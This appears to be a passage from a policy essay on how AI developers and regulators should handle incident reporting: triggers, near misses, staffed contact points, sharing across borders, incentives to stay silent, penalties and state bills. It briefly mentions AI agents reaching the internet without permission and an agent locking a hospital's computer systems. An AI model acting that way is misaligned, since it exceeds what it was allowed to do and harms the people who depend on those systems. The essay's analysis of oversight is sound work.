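If a warning takes two hours to check and one in 20 proves real, the authority spends 40 hours for each real incident. If half prove real, it spends four. Forty hours is one person's working week, which is worth spending if the real warning gives other companies ten more days to act. At 100 real incidents a year, though, the checks would take up most of the time of an office with three staff. "Reasonable belief", the trigger in New York, Illinois and CIRCIA, requires more than an engineer's first hunch but less than a finished investigation.

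None of these triggers works well when a company doesn't look for incidents, or when one team knows about an incident and another doesn't. The American rule on medical records handles both cases well because it treats a breach as discovered on the first day that any member of staff, other than the culprit, knew of it or would have known with reasonable diligence. Under such a rule, OpenAI's reporting clock might have started in late May, when an internal team first saw agents reaching the internet without permission.

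Companies could fairly object that every missed sign looks obvious in hindsight, and that a large developer's records contain thousands of oddities. The answer to this objection depends on what "reasonable diligence" means for AI, which nobody has settled. It could require a company to run the checks it promised in its safety framework.

### Near misses

Under NIS2, companies may have to report an event that could have caused serious harm, because the rules cover incidents "capable" of causing it. They can report lesser near misses voluntarily. Every three months, each country sends the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, an anonymised summary that includes these near misses, and ENISA reports its findings to governments every six months.

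Aviation has the longest experience with self-reporting. Since 1976, American pilots, controllers and mechanics have reported their own mistakes to NASA, which removes the names before anyone else sees the reports. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the aviation regulator will usually waive the penalty, though not for crimes or accidents. Pilots probably trust NASA in large part because it has no power to punish them.

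AI developers could report most near misses on a slower schedule than incidents, because the main purpose of these reports is to learn from them. Near misses that could happen again elsewhere the next day need faster reporting. If a developer cuts off a user who was getting expert help with a biological weapon, that user can try another company's model the same evening, so other developers need a warning within hours, even though nobody has been hurt.

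### Who answers at night

A 24-hour deadline works only if someone is always there to receive the report. The nuclear regulator staffs an operations centre day and night. Officials in Europe rarely file reports at weekends, according to the study of animal outbreaks, but an AI agent can keep acting through the weekend.

The International Health Regulations require every country to name a national focal point, an office that WHO can reach at any time. WHO also keeps its own contact points open around the clock. If WHO hears of a possible outbreak from another source and asks the country about it, the country must reply or at least acknowledge the request within 24 hours. WHO can then share the information confidentially with other governments before it tells the public.

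A focal point can still fail if all it can do is receive reports. A WHO review committee reported in 2021 that many focal points lacked the authority and resources to do their job, such as getting information from other ministries. This is one reason governments now also have to name a National IHR Authority. An AI office would have the same problem if its night officer could receive a report about stolen model weights but couldn't reach anyone able to judge it.

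The AI laws cover parts of this chain. California sends its reports to an emergency office that already runs a round-the-clock warning centre for natural disasters and chemical spills. The staff on duty would need to know what the report means and whom to call. NIS2 also sets a time limit for replying to the company, which the state laws don't. The reply is due within 24 hours only "where possible", but it gives the company something in return for its warning.

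The recipient also has to notice when two reports describe the same thing. On 9 November 2026 CISA introduced a new form that asks companies to describe an attack in the terms of MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hackers' methods. The agency hopes this will help it connect incidents that look separate. MITRE's similar catalogue for attacks on AI systems, ATLAS, would describe a stolen model better than a model that misbehaves on its own, so AI reports would need some new terms.

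### Across borders

When a NIS2 incident concerns two or more EU countries, the authority that received the report must inform the others and ENISA without undue delay, while protecting the company's commercial interests. The closest equivalent in the AI rules is Article 73, which requires national authorities to notify the Commission. California and Illinois may share reports with other American authorities, but their laws don't list foreign governments as recipients. If California received a report that a stolen model was running on a server in Frankfurt, the report could reach Germany only if state officials forwarded it to the federal government and federal officials then passed it on.

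Since 2024, several governments have had a network of AI safety institutes that works mainly on how to test models. Members have no duty to tell one another about incidents. They could add one without a treaty if each named an office that can be reached at any hour and they all agreed on a reporting form. Agreeing on what the recipient may do with the information would be harder. WHO has no army or intelligence service, whereas a government that learns of a dangerous weakness in a rival country's models might prefer to exploit it.

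Even within the EU, governments can't agree on a single place to send reports. The Commission proposed one entry point for all of Europe, but the member states want one in each country, plus an EU information point, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). The Netherlands, Italy, Germany, Spain, Sweden and France argued in a paper that a single portal wouldn't fix the real difficulty, which is that the underlying rules differ. A comment in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital omnibus)* (2026) cites that paper with approval.

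The objection to overlapping reporting rules has merit. Under the proposed changes, a company could owe two reports on the same incident, one within 24 hours under NIS2 and another within 96 hours under the GDPR, according to *Digital Regulation* by the law firm Osborne Clarke. American utilities face several federal agencies with different definitions and deadlines, according to *CIRCIA Harmonization* (2026), a post by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber. A common form helps in both cases because a company can fill it in once and send it to every regulator, but its lawyers will still spend the first day working out which rules apply.

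### Why those who know first hold back

The first cases of SARS appeared in Guangdong in November 2002. Chinese rules treated an outbreak as a state secret until the health ministry announced it, and local officials had reason to avoid disrupting the economy and the New Year holiday. China reported the outbreak to WHO on 11 February 2003, with 305 cases and five deaths. Ten days later an infected doctor from Guangdong checked into a Hong Kong hotel, and other guests carried the virus to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada. By July more than 8,000 people had caught it and nearly 800 had died.

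In 2021, by contrast, South African scientists and colleagues in Botswana found an unusual new coronavirus variant, and South Africa's government notified WHO on 24 November, 15 days after the earliest known sample was collected. Britain announced a ban on flights from southern Africa the next day, and the EU, the United States and others followed within days. The variant, Omicron, was already in Europe by then; it was later found in Dutch samples from 19 November. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the bans punished the country for its skill in detecting variants.

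The Regulations are meant to prevent this. Countries that restrict travel must have a scientific basis and must explain themselves to WHO, but WHO can't fine a country that ignores it. The governments that imposed the bans might reply that they had a duty to their own citizens and couldn't yet know how far Omicron had spread. That is a fair defence of any one ban, but health ministries elsewhere could see from the bans as a whole that reporting promptly can get a country cut off from travel.

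AI developers face a similar choice, for more commercial reasons. A report is a dated record that the company knew of a danger, and the lawsuit by families against OpenAI over Tumbler Ridge shows how much such knowledge can matter in court. A report may also contain customers' private conversations, or details of training that competitors would like to see. Hickman, a lawyer quoted by White & Case (2026), warns that a company that files one notification in the EU risks parallel enforcement by authorities in different countries. A rival company could easily draw South Africa's lesson from the White House's response to Anthropic's October disclosures.

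NIS2 notes that uncertainty about competition law and liability seemed to have discouraged companies from sharing information about threats with one another.

### What makes reporting safer

The easiest remedy is to keep reports confidential. Companies that report to CISA voluntarily can already have their information protected from disclosure, and the three state AI laws exempt reports from public-records requests. These protections keep reports from journalists and competitors, but they don't by themselves stop a plaintiff's lawyer from asking a court for the company's own records. Confidentiality also delays outsiders in learning from the incident. A regulator could shorten that delay by publishing a brief technical account, without the company's name, as soon as a fix for the weakness is available.

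Some laws go further and protect companies that report. Under NIS2, notifying must not in itself increase a company's liability, though the company is still liable for the poor security that caused the incident. Under CIRCIA, nobody can sue a company solely because it filed a report, or use the report as evidence in court. A victim can still sue over the same events using other evidence. This limit seems sensible for AI too, because if a report gave immunity for everything in it, a careless developer could escape responsibility by reporting.

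Penalties are meant to make silence the more expensive choice. Whether they do depends on the chance that someone finds out. Assume that reporting costs a company a certain amount in lawsuits and lost business, and that a concealed incident costs the same amount plus a fine if it comes to light:

break-even chance of discovery = cost of reporting ÷ (cost of reporting + fine)

If reporting an incident costs a company $20 million and the fine for not reporting is California's maximum of $1 million, staying silent is cheaper unless the chance of discovery is above 95%. The EU's maximum fine is 3% of turnover, or $300 million for a company with a turnover of $10 billion, which lowers the break-even chance to about 6%. This calculation leaves out conscience and the extra damage a cover-up does to a company's reputation, both of which favour reporting.

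Regulators enforce reporting deadlines. In 2021 the Dutch data protection authority fined Booking.com €475,000 for reporting a breach 22 days late. Personal liability may frighten executives more. In 2022 a US jury convicted Uber's former security chief, Joe Sullivan, for hiding from federal investigators the theft of 57 million people's data. But heavy penalties give companies a reason to avoid finding out about incidents, especially if the clock starts only when they actually know of one. A fairer system would punish concealment much more than an honest late discovery, and would reduce the penalty for companies that come forward themselves, as the GDPR allows.

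Whistleblowers are the remedy when a company decides to stay silent. The full extent of SARS in Beijing came out because Jiang Yanyong, a retired military surgeon, told journalists in April 2003 that the city's hospitals had far more cases than the government admitted. Within weeks the government dismissed the health minister and Beijing's mayor and raised the city's official count from 37 to 339, though it detained Jiang the following year.

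California protects AI employees who warn the authorities about catastrophic risks, but only if their job is to assess or manage such risks. Lawmakers removed whistleblower protection from New York's RAISE Act before it passed. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls this a missed opportunity and describes such protection as cheap and highly effective. Even if the California law had been in force at the time, it would probably not have helped the OpenAI employees who wanted to call the police about the Tumbler Ridge attacker, because one person planning a shooting falls well short of the law's definition of a catastrophic risk.

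### Current proposals

State bills still differ widely. CSIS, whose comparison runs to June 2026, found that a Massachusetts bill, S. 2630, would copy California's 15-day deadline, with 24 hours for an imminent danger to life. Under a Michigan bill, H.B. 4668, developers could decide whether and how to report. That would avoid unnecessary reports, but it leaves the decision with the party that has the most to lose from reporting. The American government has already tried voluntary reporting for cyberattacks. CSIS suggests that Congress treat the state laws as experiments. So far Congress can learn little about deadlines from them, since New York's and Illinois's laws haven't taken effect and California's reports are secret.

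Developers have put more effort into sharing information with one another. The framework Anthropic proposed to legislators in 2025 focused on publishing safety practices and set no deadline for reporting incidents. That year, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, agreed to share information about weaknesses and threats. This can be faster than going through a regulator because warnings go directly to the engineers who can fix a model. But it leaves out non-members, including most developers whose models anyone can download, and outsiders can't check whether members are sharing information.

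Researchers led by Shayne Longpre proposed a broader version in March 2025. Anyone who finds a flaw in a general-purpose model would send a standard report to a coordination centre, which would pass it to every developer likely to have the same flaw. Researchers who acted in good faith would have legal protection. However, a central list of unfixed flaws would be valuable to attackers. Software companies manage the same risk by telling the affected makers first and publishing only after a fixed period, often 90 days. That works less well for AI models with public weights, since the makers can't fix existing copies.

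The US government's AI plan of July 2025 also called for a centre where companies and agencies could share warnings about AI security threats. If the government builds it, CIRCIA offers a way to connect it to a legal duty to report, because some AI incidents will also be cyber incidents at power companies or hospitals. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said in September that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting CIRCIA's final rule into existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). A hospital whose computer systems were locked by an AI agent might then report within 72 hours, while the agent's developer, which could know far more about the attack, might have no duty to report.
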